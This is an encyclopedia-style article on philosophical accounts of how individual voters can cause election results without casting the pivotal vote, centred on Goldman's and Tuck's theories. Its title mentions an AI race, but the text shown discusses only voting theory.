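# Causal contribution accounts of voting and participation in an AI race

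## Elections that no single vote decides

Causal contribution accounts of voting are theories in philosophy and political science that say a voter can help cause an election result without casting the deciding vote. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman published one in 1999, and Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought, published another in 2008. Goldman counts every vote for the winner as a partial cause of the win, while Tuck counts only the votes that settled the election as causes. Both were responding to an older argument from economics that hardly anyone in a large electorate has a reason to vote, because hardly anyone's vote changes the result.

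Suppose a bad candidate wins an election by five million votes to four million. When a neighbour complains about the result, one of the candidate's voters replies that staying at home would have changed nothing. This is true, since the candidate would still have won by 999,999 votes. A pivotal vote (also called a decisive vote or a swing vote) is one without which the result would have been different, and nobody cast one in this election. But all five million supporters can give the same reply. If it clears one of them, it clears them all, which would mean that no one helped to elect the candidate.

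The word "without" in that definition is slightly ambiguous, because a supporter of the winner might have abstained or might have voted for the other side. Goldman (1999) observes in a note to *Why Citizens Should Vote* that either change can turn a victory into a tie. In a race that ends 501 to 500, one abstention among the winner's supporters produces a tie, and one switch makes the other candidate win. At 501 to 499, an abstention doesn't change the result, but a switch produces a tie. At a margin of a million, the distinction doesn't matter because neither change would affect the result.

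### The calculus of voting

The economist Anthony Downs, in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), built this arithmetic into a rule for deciding whether to vote at all. Mladenović and Vasić (2024), in *A New Solution to the Rational Voter Paradox*, state the rule as an inequality. A rational citizen votes if and only if

*pB* > *C*

Here *B* is the benefit to the citizen if the preferred party wins rather than its rival. *C* is the cost of voting, mostly the time it takes to get to the polls and learn about the candidates. *p* is the probability that the citizen's own vote will be pivotal. *B* is multiplied by *p* because only a pivotal vote secures the benefit. In every other case, the preferred party wins or loses regardless of the citizen's vote, and the citizen still bears *C*.

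Suppose that the right result is worth $10,000 to a voter, and that voting takes $15 worth of time. Voting is then worthwhile only if *p* is greater than about 1 in 670. In national elections, *p* is far smaller. The political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, in a 1968 paper that Goldman cites, put it at 1 in 100 million for an American presidential election. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used state-by-state forecasts from a week before the 2008 presidential election. Nearly every state casts its electoral college votes as a block, so they multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for an electoral college win by the chance that the state's own vote would be tied if so. The average was 1 in 60 million. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado it was about 1 in 10 million, and in safe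 states, as Ridge (2021) reports in *Voting for Less than the Best*, around 1 in 1 billion. Gelman (2016) gave higher figures for the closest states in 2016, between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 5 million.

All such figures depend on a model, and the choice of model can change them enormously. *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) describes how some theorists treat voters as weighted coins and calculate the chance that exactly half of the tosses come up heads. With 100 million other voters and a perfectly fair coin, that chance is about 1 in 12,500. If the coin is weighted 51 to 49, the chance is a decimal point followed by more than 8,000 zeros before the first other digit. With so many independent tosses, the share of heads is almost certain to be very close to 51 per cent, so the model gives the trailing side practically no chance of winning.

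Forecasters do not know exactly how far the electorate leans towards one candidate, and this uncertainty affects the chance of a tie. If they think a candidate's share of 100 million votes is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45 and 55 per cent, there are about 10 million possible totals in that range. Only one of them is a tie, so its chance is about 1 in 10 million.

*A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) shares a short proof to the same effect by the philosopher Toby Ord. It covers single-level elections, which have no electoral college. Ord assumes only that the probabilities of the possible vote shares rise to one peak and fall away on either side. He concludes that *p* cannot be much lower than 1 in *N*, where *N* is the number of voters, unless the result is a foregone conclusion. If the underdog has a 10 per cent chance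 of winning among 100 million voters, for example, about 50 million possible vote totals would give the underdog a win, and their probabilities add up to 10 per cent. If the peak lies on the favourite's side, a tie is at least as likely as any of those totals, so *p* is at least 10 per cent divided by 50 million, or 1 in 500 million. Zach Barnett, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, defends a floor of 1 in *N*, though critics have questioned how realistic his model is.

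There are also practical worries. Ridge points out that a presidential race that close would trigger a recount, which would then have to come out the same way. A recount makes the threshold for winning less sharp, but one more vote still makes a favourable recount slightly more likely, so this correction seems smaller than it first looks. Ridge's stronger point is that if voters ought to study the candidates before choosing, *C* is much larger than the burden of a trip to the polling station.

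For a self-interested voter, though, the dispute over *p* hardly matters. At 1 in 60 million, a $10,000 stake in the result gives an expected benefit of a sixtieth of a cent. At 1 in 1 million, the top of the range for 2016, it gives one cent. Downs also concluded that such voters will not bother to inform themselves, which he called rational ignorance. Yet well over a hundred million Americans vote in a presidential election, and most of them presumably do not think they are making a mistake. This mismatch is called the paradox of voting, or the rational voter paradox.

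Riker and Ordeshook's way out was to add a term. On their version a citizen votes if and only if

*pB* + *D* > *C*

where *D* stands for the satisfaction of doing one's duty as a citizen. Since nothing multiplies *D* by a tiny probability, a modest sense of duty is enough to outweigh the cost. The repair has a price. According to a retrospective on the paper, *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), the original aim had been to show that people respond logically to how competitive an election is, and the new term raised the question whether voting had become rational only because "rational" had become a tautology. Anyone who votes can, after all, be credited with a large enough *D*. Other theorists have put the pleasure of expressing support where Riker and Ordeshook put duty, or have enlarged *B* to take in the benefit to everybody else. Mladenović and Vasić object that in all these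 versions moral considerations do most of the work, and ask why they should sit inside a calculation of expected benefit at all.

For the voter with the angry neighbour, a more specific shortcoming of *D* is that it has no bearing on whether the voter helped bring about the win. The satisfaction of having done one's duty can be just as great whether the candidate wins or loses by a million votes.

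### Three questions behind one excuse

The calculus of voting is meant to guide a decision before an election, when nobody knows the margin. The voter in the example is defending against a complaint after the election, when the margin is known. The exchange mixes together the questions of whether the voter helped cause the result, whether the voter is to blame for it, and whether the voter had a reason to act otherwise.

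"Staying at home would have changed nothing" can seem to answer whether a voter caused the result, whether they are to blame for it, and whether they had reason to act otherwise, but each answer depends on unstated premises. "I did not cause this" requires the premise that an act causes only what would not have happened without it. "I am not to blame for this" also requires the premise that people are to blame for a result only if they helped cause it. "I had no reason to act otherwise" depends instead on a premise close to Downs's, that the only reason for or against casting a vote is the chance that it will change the result. One can reject any of these premises and keep the others.

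Causal responsibility means having been a cause of a result, and moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame for it. Nick (2021), in *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?*, treats causal responsibility as one of several conditions for moral responsibility. A morally responsible citizen must also have acted voluntarily, had some awareness of what the act might lead to, and been capable of weighing its risks and benefits. A voter who marks the wrong name because of a misprinted ballot paper has done as much to elect the candidate as any other supporter, but deserves no blame for it. Someone whose postal vote for a bad candidate gets lost has not helped elect the candidate, though others may still think badly of the attempt. A citizen can also have a reason to vote that doesn't depend on the vote's effect, such as having promised a parent to do so.

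### Spare causes and sufficient sets

Under the counterfactual test, an act counts as a cause of a result only if the result would not have happened without it. Nick calls the corresponding idea about people the Individual Difference Principle, a name taken from the philosopher Christopher Kutz: people are causally responsible only for what they individually made a difference to. The test works well enough in everyday cases, but it runs into difficulty when a result would have happened even without one of its causes, which can occur in two ways.

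Overdetermination is the name for a result with more causes in place than it needed, none of which took precedence over the others. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, gives the example of a man in front of a firing squad, with two bullets passing through his heart at the same moment. Take away either bullet and he dies anyway. In pre-emption, by contrast, one cause produces the result before a rival, which would have been enough, can take effect. Nick borrows an example from Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, in which one person poisons a victim's tea and another shoots the victim dead just before the first sip. (Some writers, David Lewis among them, use "overdetermination" for both kinds of case.)

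The counterfactual test implies that nobody's act was a cause in either the firing squad case or the tea case. This is plainly wrong about the tea, because the gunman killed the victim, who never drank the poison. The firing squad is harder. Mackie thought that people would ordinarily hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death, and that the ordinary concept of a cause does not deal clearly with such cases. Wright holds that each of two such causes contributed. Even on Mackie's more cautious view, the counterfactual test is incomplete, because it gives the wrong answer about the tea.

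Mackie, a philosopher, and Wright, a legal scholar, both begin with combinations of conditions. A sufficient set is a set of actual votes or other acts that is enough, in the circumstances, to produce the result. It is minimally sufficient if removing any member would make it insufficient. Mackie's example is a house fire that started with a short circuit. The short circuit was not enough by itself, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. It was also not necessary for the house to burn, since an overturned oil stove could have set it alight. Mackie calls such a condition an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result.

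Wright's NESS test takes its name from the phrase "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, something helped cause a result if and only if some set of actual conditions was sufficient for the result and would not have been sufficient without it. This follows the more careful wording in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright 2001), which makes explicit that the element must be necessary for the set's sufficiency. Otherwise anything could pass. For example, a set of conditions that is enough to burn down a house is still enough when it also includes the pink ribbon in the fire-starter's hair, but it would also be enough without the ribbon. The requirement that the conditions be actual is equally important, and it is how the test handles the tea. The victim never drank the poison, which death by poisoning requires, so the set that includes the poison was never complete.

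Wright's example of seven polluters has the same structure as a lopsided election. It takes at least five units of pollution to injure someone, and seven people each release one unit at the same time into a single cloud. If any one of them had released nothing, the other six units would still have caused the injury, so by the counterfactual test no polluter caused it. But any four units are too few, and adding any other polluter's unit makes five, so each of the seven passes the NESS test. Each polluter belongs to 15 of the 21 possible groups of five. Wright adds that if five units arrive early and do the damage before the other two get there, only those five are causes.

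Mackie's and Wright's definitions look similar and agree about the short circuit, but they differ when there is a spare cause. Mackie thinks that when people say one thing caused another, they usually imply both that it was an INUS condition and that no sufficient set without it was present. Neither bullet in the firing squad meets the second requirement, since the other bullet was there too. Wright's definition doesn't include that requirement, which is why Nick relies on Wright and not on Mackie when discussing elections.

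### A committee that votes six to three

Suppose a nine-member town committee votes on a motion to close the public library. The motion needs five votes in favour, a majority of the full membership, even if some members don't vote. Six members (A to F) vote for closure and three (G, H and I) vote against, so the motion passes.

None of the nine votes is pivotal. If A had abstained, the five remaining votes for closure would still have been enough. If A had voted against, the motion would have passed by five to four. The same is true of B, C, D, E and F. On the losing side, if G had voted for closure instead, the motion would still have passed, by seven to two.

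Now suppose that F had voted against closure. The motion passes with exactly five votes, and each of the five is pivotal, because the library stays open if any of them drops out. By the counterfactual test, five people cause the closure when the vote is five to four, but nobody causes it when the vote is six to three. It is odd that adding F's support would mean A, B, C, D and E no longer had a part in passing the motion. The voter's excuse relies on the same reasoning in a larger election.

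The six votes for closure form a sufficient set, but not a minimally sufficient one, because any five of them are enough. There are six minimally sufficient sets, each leaving out a different vote. Every vote for closure belongs to five of these sets, so all six votes pass the NESS test. G's vote fails it, because adding that vote to those of A, B, C, D and E leaves a set that was already sufficient. On Mackie's stricter reading of "caused", none of the six votes qualifies, since for each one there was a group of five that was sufficient without it. The same method applies to the election that opened the puzzle. Against four million votes for the loser, a minimally sufficient set contains 4,000,001 of the winner's five million, and every vote for the winner belongs to a vast number of such sets.

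The timing of the votes may also matter. If all nine members raise their hands at once, no group of five votes before another, and the closure is overdetermined. But if the clerk calls the roll in alphabetical order, the motion has its fifth vote as soon as E answers. F votes after that, so F's vote begins to look like the pollution that drifted in after the injury.

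## Goldman's account, on which every vote for the winner is a partial cause

When the nine committee members raise their hands together, none of the six votes to close the library comes first. Goldman treats large elections the same way, because election rules give every valid vote the same standing no matter when it comes in. On his account, all six members helped close the library, and all five million of the bad candidate's supporters helped elect him or her.

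Downs's rule was about self-interest. *Why Citizens Should Vote* is mainly about citizens' moral or "quasi-moral" reasons for voting, though Goldman thinks the answer may sometimes bear on self-interest too. Mladenović and Vasić explain that people can earn moral credit for helping to elect the morally better candidate, but that the credit is only quasi-moral when the candidates are morally on a par and the one they help to elect is more competent.

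### Ten friends and a snowbank

Goldman argues from cases outside politics. In one, which Ridge recounts, each member of a firing squad can truthfully claim that the target would have died anyway. Ridge adds that it would be perverse to infer that none of them is causally responsible for the death. In another case, ten friends push a car out of a snowbank when three would have been enough. Goldman holds that every push had some influence on the car and that every friend deserves some thanks.

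People sometimes thank a friend just for trying, even if the car never moves. Goldman acknowledges this in a note to *Why Citizens Should Vote*, but replies that the effort in his example succeeded, and that the driver is thanking the friends for getting the car out.

The best-known modern version of the counterfactual test comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, or if a chain of such dependences links them. If any one of the ten people had not pushed, the car would still have come out. Mladenović and Vasić write that at most three pushes could count as causes if only decisive contributions mattered. Strictly, none would, and the driver would have nobody to thank, because no push is necessary when there are nine others.

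Lewis knew about such cases. In postscripts that he published in 1986, he suggested that the cause may be a larger event, which here would consist of all ten pushes together. Without that event, the car would presumably have stayed in the snow. Goldman thinks this may be right but points out a complication. If the ten pushes had not taken place, perhaps five of the friends would still have pushed, and five would have been enough. Even if Lewis is right about the larger event, his suggestion leaves open whether any one friend was a cause. (The philosopher Carolina Sartorio, whom Ridge follows, thinks a group can cause something without each member causing it.)

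The snowbank is less like an election than it first seems, because every push makes some difference. Ten people can free a car faster than three, and each of them can push less hard. This may be part of why it feels natural to thank all ten. An extra vote for a candidate who is already winning increases the margin but does not change who wins. The firing squad is closer to an election, because one bullet more or less may not affect the death, but Mackie thought ordinary speakers would hesitate over cases of this kind. The examples therefore make Goldman's view attractive but do not prove it, and he still needs a definition that explains why every push counts.

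### Membership of any minimally sufficient set

Goldman bases the definition on Mackie's INUS conditions. Suppose the ten friends are equally strong, so that any three of them could free the car. One friend's push was not enough by itself, but it was a necessary part of a trio's combined push, which was enough. That particular trio was not necessary, since others were available, so the friend's push is an INUS condition. Each friend belongs to 36 of the 120 possible trios.

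Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014) explain in *Voting and Causal Responsibility* that, on Goldman's view, a vote is a "partial" or "contributory" cause of a win if it belongs to any minimally sufficient set of votes. In the library vote, each of the six supporters belongs to five of the six minimally sufficient sets. All six are therefore contributory causes of the closure, and nobody has to find out which five votes "really" closed the library. The odd result of the counterfactual test also disappears, because F's support adds a sixth cause without cancelling the other five.

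To get this result, Goldman has to drop Mackie's second requirement, that no sufficient set lacking the cause was present. His rule then gives the same results for votes as Wright's NESS test. Anyone who thinks the second requirement is part of the meaning of "cause" will not accept the rule merely because the votes are INUS conditions.

A more general complaint about INUS conditions is that they seem to rule out causes that only make their effects more probable. A drug can cause a recovery even if nothing in the circumstances guaranteed that the patient would recover. Goldman accepts this but thinks it isn't a problem for elections, because whenever someone wins, some set of votes is enough for the win. This seems right, at least given the rules for counting votes.

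Under Goldman's rule, a citizen can also be far more likely to be a cause of the result than to cast the deciding vote. Brennan and Sayre-McCord note that if a candidate is certain to win, a vote for that candidate is certain to be one of the causes. If the candidate has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the vote has about a 60 per cent chance of being one. Gelman and his colleagues put the average chance of casting a pivotal vote in 2008 at 1 in 60 million. The two figures measure different things, however. Goldman's measure does not distinguish a vote in a landslide from a vote in a race that one ballot decided, because both are contributory causes. In a passage that Ridge quotes, Goldman admits that he does not know how contributors should share the credit when there are more of them than a good result required.

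### Votes as forces in a tug of war

Under the sufficient-set rule, the three members who opposed the closure did not cause it. A member who stayed at home would not have caused it either. The rule therefore treats an opponent and an absentee alike, although the opponent tried to stop the closure.

Goldman compares an election to a tug of war. People pull the rope in opposite directions, and its movement depends on the sum of their pulls. A vote for a candidate is a positive force on that candidate's election, a vote against is a negative force, and an abstention is zero. Ridge calls this Goldman's "vectoral" model, since a vector has a direction as well as a size.

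The library committee's motion currently passes if it gets five votes, so abstaining hurts it as much as voting against it. To fit the model, suppose instead that the motion passes whenever more members vote for it than against it. Six votes to three then gives a net force of +3. If G had stayed at home instead of voting against, the force would have been +4, and if G had voted for closure, it would have been +5. If A, who voted for closure, had stayed at home, the force would have been +2, and if A had voted against, it would have been +1.

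This gives losing votes a causal role too. G's vote worked against the closure but was not enough to prevent it. *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015), a short critical discussion of Goldman, describes such votes as serving to "counteract" the winner's. The model also supports Goldman's claim that voting for the winner contributes more to the win than abstaining does. In the committee, supporting the motion rather than abstaining adds one unit of force in its favor, and supporting rather than opposing it adds two.

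John Staddon suggested to Goldman that positive and negative numbers could replace vectors, because a rope moves along a single line. Goldman replies that this will not work for a race with three candidates, where a vote for one is a vote for neither of the others, and adds that he uses "vector" loosely for any interplay of opposing forces. He also assumes that votes carry equal weight. He applies this assumption even to the electoral college by dividing an American presidential election into two steps. Citizens' votes count equally in the race for any given elector, and the electors' ballots count equally in the race for president.

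In the tug-of-war model, every vote changes the net force, which in a two-way race is just the margin. But a candidate wins with a net force of either +2 or +3, so changing the net force does not establish that a vote helped to cause the win. The sufficient-set rule is still needed for that. The model is most useful for comparing what a citizen did with what the citizen could have done.

Goldman needs that comparison to blame people who abstain. As Ridge explains, Goldman does not think that an abstention causes anybody's victory. But an eligible citizen who stayed at home could have voted against the winner, which would have added an opposing force. For Goldman, this makes the citizen causally responsible in a broad sense, though not a cause of the result. In support, he points out that many commentators on the Holocaust condemn people, especially officials, who failed to speak out at the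 time, even where one person's speech would not have changed the outcome. This example shows that people do blame others for such silence, but it is less clear that they do so because of a missing causal contribution, since an official who keeps quiet may also be guilty of cowardice or of betraying a public trust.

### From causing a win to a reason to vote

Ridge breaks the rest of Goldman's argument into separate claims. With the conclusion added, it runs roughly as follows.

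1. A vote for the winner is a partial cause of the win, even if it is not pivotal.
2. Voting for a candidate contributes more to that candidate's election than abstaining does, and voting for an opponent works against it.
3. People who contribute to a good result for the right reason deserve some credit. People who contribute to a bad result, or who could have opposed it and did not, may deserve some blame.
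4. The fact that an act would earn credit or avoid blame is a good reason to do it.
5. So citizens have a reason to vote for the better candidate, even if their votes will not be pivotal.

The sufficient-set rule supports the first claim and the tug of war supports the second, but neither is enough for the third. Someone who votes for the better candidate only to win a bet has contributed as much as any other supporter, but not for the right reason. Mladenović and Vasić quote Goldman as holding that voters gain a certain moral or quasi-moral status whether or not anyone else knows how they voted. Ballots are usually secret, so the argument would apply to far fewer votes if only public praise and blame counted.

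Claims 1 to 3 concern how to judge people once the result is known. The fourth turns that judgement into advice for someone who is still deciding, and it is the easiest of the four to doubt. *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* accepts that surplus votes contribute causally but denies that contributing to a good outcome is, by itself, much of a reason to act.

If the fourth claim holds, a citizen does not need to predict the winner. Ridge calls this reasoning a dominance argument, meaning that one option is better than another however the uncertain facts turn out. The table assumes that the citizen knows which candidate is better and would vote for the right reason.

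| | The better candidate wins | The worse candidate wins |
|---|---|---|
| **Vote for the better candidate** | Credit for helping to bring about a good result | No blame, because the vote worked against the bad result |
| **Abstain** | No credit for the result | Some blame for not opposing it |

Voting is better than abstaining in both columns, but the table leaves out the cost of voting, which is the same whoever wins. If voting takes $15 worth of time, it dominates only if the credit in one column and the avoided blame in the other are each worth more than $15 to the citizen.

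In the last note of *Why Citizens Should Vote*, Goldman concedes that the whole approach may just be a special case of rational choice. All that is needed is to count being a partial cause of a good result, or deserving credit for it, as one of the possible outcomes of voting. The concession is easy to write in the notation of the calculus of voting. Let *q* be the probability that the better candidate wins, *a* the value to the citizen of the credit, and *b* the value of avoiding the blame. The citizen should then vote if

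*pB* + *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* > *C*

Suppose that *q* is 60 per cent, the credit is worth $20 and avoiding the blame is worth $10. The two new terms add up to $16, which is enough to cover a cost of $15 even if *p* is zero.

The new terms resemble Riker and Ordeshook's *D* and raise the same worry about tautology. But *a* and *b* are more constrained than *D*, because they depend on there being a better candidate and on the citizen knowing who it is. Someone who thinks the two candidates are equally good gets nothing from either term, though a sense of duty could still lead that person to vote. Goldman claims only that voting might be rational on many occasions for citizens who value these outcomes enough. He leaves open whether a choice made for such moral stakes should count as self-interested.

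Goldman also speculates that many people vote because they already understand that their votes contribute. Political campaigns make people feel part of a team, and Goldman thinks this feeling has a sound basis, since team members can contribute to a result they all want. Brennan and Sayre-McCord agree that the wish to be a cause of a candidate's victory could bring people to the polls. That wish would help explain turnout even if it gave people no good reason to vote.

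### Why the voter has to be informed

The dominance argument does not apply to someone who cannot tell which candidate is better, since that person might vote for the worse one and earn blame instead of credit. Goldman therefore does not want to encourage citizens to vote, "full stop" (quoted by Mladenović and Vasić), but to vote after gathering enough information. The relevant information includes the candidates' track records, party affiliations, supporters and promises, and their accusations against each other. Goldman is not convinced that an uninformed citizen who has run out of time to learn has any duty to vote.

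Even informed citizens can be wrong about which candidate is better. According to Brennan and Sayre-McCord, Goldman holds that a person whose preferred candidate is worse has no objective reason to vote for that candidate. The person may still have a subjective reason, if the evidence suggested that the candidate was better.

Brennan and Sayre-McCord think this kind of uncertainty could turn Goldman's account into an argument for abstaining. Suppose one candidate is sure to win, and a citizen is 60 per cent confident that this is the better candidate. Suppose also that helping to elect the better candidate earns one unit of credit, while helping to elect the worse one earns two units of blame. Voting for the sure winner then has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2, or −0.2. Abstaining carries a 40 per cent risk of blame for not opposing a bad winner. If that blame is less than half a unit,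 abstaining has the higher expected value.

The result depends on how much guilt over a bad vote weighs against satisfaction over a good one. Brennan and Sayre-McCord do not measure these weights, but they think guilt most likely weighs more. If so, persuading citizens that they are causes of election results may reduce turnout, and those who still vote will include the overconfident as well as the well informed. Even a citizen who is sure which candidate is better may prefer to abstain if both are bad. This objection mainly challenges Goldman's explanation of why people vote. His account can accommodate it as advice, since he never claimed that everyone should vote regardless of what they know.

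### The jury theorem

Mladenović and Vasić accept Goldman's account but think it incomplete. In their view, it does not by itself resolve the rational voter paradox, and Goldman's concession leaves it too close to the calculus of voting. To give the account its own logic, they turn to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

Condorcet's jury theorem is about the chance that a majority is right. Suppose that one of two options is correct and that an odd number of voters, *n*, choose between them independently. Each voter has the same probability *r* of being right, and a majority is *m* = (*n* + 1)/2 votes. The probability that the majority is right is

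*P*(*n*) = Σ [*n*! / (*i*!(*n* − *i*)!)] *r*ⁱ(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs from *i* = *m* to *i* = *n*. In other words, it adds up the chances of exactly *m* voters being right, exactly *m* + 1, and so on up to all of them. If *r* is 0.6, a single voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three voters about 65 per cent, and a majority of nine about 73 per cent. As long as *r* is above one half, *P*(*n*) rises towards certainty as the group grows. At 0.6, Mladenović and Vasić report, about 250 voters are enough for near certainty. If *r* is below one half, the theorem works in reverse, and a large majority is almost sure to be wrong.

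Real electorates do not meet these assumptions, but weaker ones are often enough. Voters can differ in ability if their average reliability is above one half and the electorate is large. The theorem also has versions for more than two options. Discussion before the vote does no harm if people still make up their own minds, but a crowd that copies one opinion leader is only as reliable as that leader. In a later revision that allows for influences common to all voters, larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability can level off short of certainty.

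Mladenović and Vasić connect the theorem to Goldman by interpreting his demand for information as a demand that voters be more likely than not to choose correctly. When the theorem's conditions hold, they argue, citizens have an epistemic reason to vote, one based on getting the right answer. Citizens also have a duty to vote, because voting for the right option can earn them moral credit. The argument thus starts from informed citizens and arrives at a solution to the paradox of voting, reversing the order of Downs's argument.

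The theorem does make Goldman's demand for information more precise. It is much less clear that it gives anyone a new reason to vote. Consider what happens when two more voters join a group of *n*. They turn a wrong majority into a right one only if the correct option was one vote short and both of them choose it. They turn a right majority into a wrong one only if the correct option was one vote ahead and both of them reject it. In every other case, they leave the result as it was. The gain in reliability is therefore

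*P*(*n* + 2) − *P*(*n*) = (2*r* − 1) [*n*! / (*m*!(*n* − *m*)!)] *r*ᵐ(1 − *r*)ᵐ

and all of it comes from elections that were one vote apart. With *r* at 0.6, going from three voters to five adds about 3.5 percentage points. Going from 1,001 to 1,003 adds about 3 chances in a trillion. Mladenović and Vasić wanted a logic that did not depend on decisive votes, but the theorem's growing reliability comes entirely from the chance that additional votes will be decisive.

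The philosopher Jason Brennan raises a related objection. He supposes that voting costs $1 and that choosing correctly is worth $10 trillion. Even then, the 100,003rd voter adds so little to the electorate's reliability that voting is not worth the dollar. Mladenović and Vasić answer that many elections are smaller than this, and that the best size for an electorate may be larger when abilities vary or there are many options. Both points are fair, but they only change how large an electorate must be before another vote stops being worthwhile.

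The theorem also cannot give an ignorant citizen a reason to become informed, because it assumes that voters are already reliable. Relaxing the assumption so that only average reliability matters makes this worse, since one more ignorant voter in an electorate of millions then does almost no damage.

Mladenović and Vasić also object that, by Downs's reasoning, every citizen should stay at home, not just one. But *p* depends on what other people are likely to do. If most of them stayed at home, *p* would rise and the conclusion would change for the rest.

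Their main answer to Jason Brennan is that each additional voter can still earn moral credit, even after the group has become practically certain to choose correctly. This is Goldman's own argument, and it depends on his fourth claim, that the prospect of credit is a reason to act. If that claim is true, the additional voter has a reason to vote even without the theorem, and if it is false, the theorem does not supply one.

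## Tuck's account, on which only the votes that settled the election are causes

Goldman sees no need to find out which five of the six votes closed the library. But Richard Tuck thinks that one particular set of five did, and that a vote outside that set was not a cause. If the clerk calls the roll in alphabetical order, F votes after those five, so F's vote was not a cause.

Tuck set out this view in *Free Riding* (2008), which argues against the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson argued that people usually have no reason to contribute to a large group's projects. One worker's union dues, for example, make no noticeable difference to what the union achieves, and the worker benefits with or without paying. Olson thought unselfish people had no reason to contribute either. As Runciman recounts in *Why Not Eat an Eclair?*, a review of Tuck's book, Olson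 compared them to someone who tries to hold back a flood with a pail.

### Projects with a threshold

Tuck replies that an election differs from a flood because it has a threshold, a number of votes that guarantees victory. Removing a pail of water lowers a river imperceptibly, but a candidate either has enough votes or does not. Runciman illustrates the point with a lifeboat that takes six people to lift. When five are on the beach and a sixth arrives, nobody thinks that the sixth lifts the boat alone. If the six are stealing the boat, the law holds each of them fully responsible. Tuck likewise holds that the vote that reaches the threshold does so only because of the votes before it, so all of them play an equal part.

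Tuck discusses projects without a sharp threshold separately, because they raise the paradox of the heap, in which no single grain seems to turn a few grains into a heap. He advises acting as if there were a threshold. A ship's captain cannot say exactly how close to the rocks is too close, but two yards is clearly dangerous and two miles is clearly safe, so it makes sense to pick a distance in between and stay at least that far away. Someone deciding whether to join a march can reason the same way about the size of the crowd.

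Runciman thinks real elections are more like the captain's problem than Tuck allows. A recount in a British constituency almost never gives the same figures as the first count, and the counting goes on until one side gives up. When a candidate won Winchester by two votes in 1997, the loser persuaded a court to void the result because officials had not stamped some ballot papers properly. But uncertainty about the count blurs the threshold only in very close races. If the vote is five million to four million, the winner clearly had enough votes even if the exact figures are uncertain.

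Tuck also distinguishes Olson's argument from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Each player in that game clearly affects the other, whereas Olson's argument depends on one person's contribution having no noticeable effect. Tuck thinks many joint projects are closer to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each would rather swerve than crash. People may want others to do the work, but would rather do their share than see the project collapse. Amadae, in *Richard Tuck, Free Riding*, objects that Tuck makes this point only in passing and never directly responds to the political theorist Russell Hardin, who analysed collective action as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The worry is that people whose contributions do have effects may still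 gain by leaving the work to others.

### The police officer and the lifeguard

The threshold alone does not explain what happens when a candidate has more votes than needed. Tuck addresses this case with two examples, which Brennan and Sayre-McCord recount. A police officer shoots a robber dead while a colleague stands ready to fire if the first shot misses. A lifeguard rescues a swimmer while another lifeguard stands by. The officer killed the robber and the lifeguard saved the swimmer, even though their colleagues would otherwise have done the same.

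Both are cases of pre-emption, like the shooting of the victim who was about to drink poisoned tea, but they differ from an election in two ways. First, the officer's shot was enough to kill the robber, whereas one vote is not enough to elect anyone. The lifeboat example addresses this difference by showing how several people can share in doing what none of them could do alone. The second difference, which is harder to address, is that the surplus voters did vote, whereas the second officer never fired. The surplus voters seem more like the members of Goldman's firing squad, who all shoot.

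Tuck therefore needs a reason to compare surplus votes to the shot that the second officer never fired, and he finds one in voting by roll call. In ancient Rome, citizens voted one after another until a candidate had enough votes to win. In a lecture at King's College London, Tuck (2019) restates the argument and imagines that the deciding voter votes while many supporters of the same candidate are still waiting in line. If that voter had stayed at home, someone further back would have supplied the missing vote. The deciding vote was therefore not necessary for the candidate to win, but it completed a set of votes that was sufficient. The people still in line are like the second officer because they never got to vote.

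Tuck extends this reasoning to modern British elections, in which clerks count paper ballots into piles. In a passage that Brennan and Sayre-McCord quote, he writes that at some point a candidate's piles reach "the precise figure necessary for a majority". Those ballots have elected the candidate, and ballots counted later add nothing to the win. If there is a recount, the first count did not settle the election, and the ballots that first reach a majority in the new count elect the winner. Amadae notes that a recount could therefore move a ballot into the effective set.

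### The chance of belonging to the set

Voters usually cannot know where in the pile their ballots fell, but they can work out the chance that their ballots belonged to the set that settled the election. Brennan and Sayre-McCord call this probability *g*. Suppose that *M* people vote and *N* of them back the winner. The other *M* − *N* back the loser, so the winner needs *M* − *N* + 1 votes. If a given ballot for the winner is equally likely to be anywhere in the winner's pile, the chance that it is among the first *M* − *N* + 1 is

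*g* = (*M* − *N* + 1) / *N*

If the winner gets 6,000 votes and the loser gets 3,999, the winner needed 4,000 to win, so *g* is 4,000/6,000, or two-thirds. If 62 million people vote for the winner and 58 million for the loser, *g* is about 58/62, or 0.94.

The probability *h* that one's own vote will be pivotal is far smaller than *g*, and it falls as the electorate grows. If every vote total grows a thousandfold, *g* hardly changes, because it depends on the proportions. In the model that treats voters as fair coins, *h* is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so doubling the electorate cuts *h* by about 29 per cent. (Brennan and Sayre-McCord put the fall at about 40 per cent, which seems to be a slip.) If forecasters are unsure which way the electorate leans, as they usually are, doubling its size roughly halves *h*.

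The margin affects *g* much more than size does. When a candidate wins by one vote, *g* is 1, since the winner needed every vote. When a candidate wins by 9,000 to 999, *g* is one-ninth. On Goldman's account, the margin makes no difference.

Since *g* applies only to votes for the winner, citizens deciding beforehand must also consider whether their candidate will win. Suppose either candidate is equally likely to win by 62 million votes to 58 million. A supporter of either one then has about a 47 per cent chance (half of 0.94) of helping to cause a win. That is still millions of times larger than any realistic estimate of *h*.

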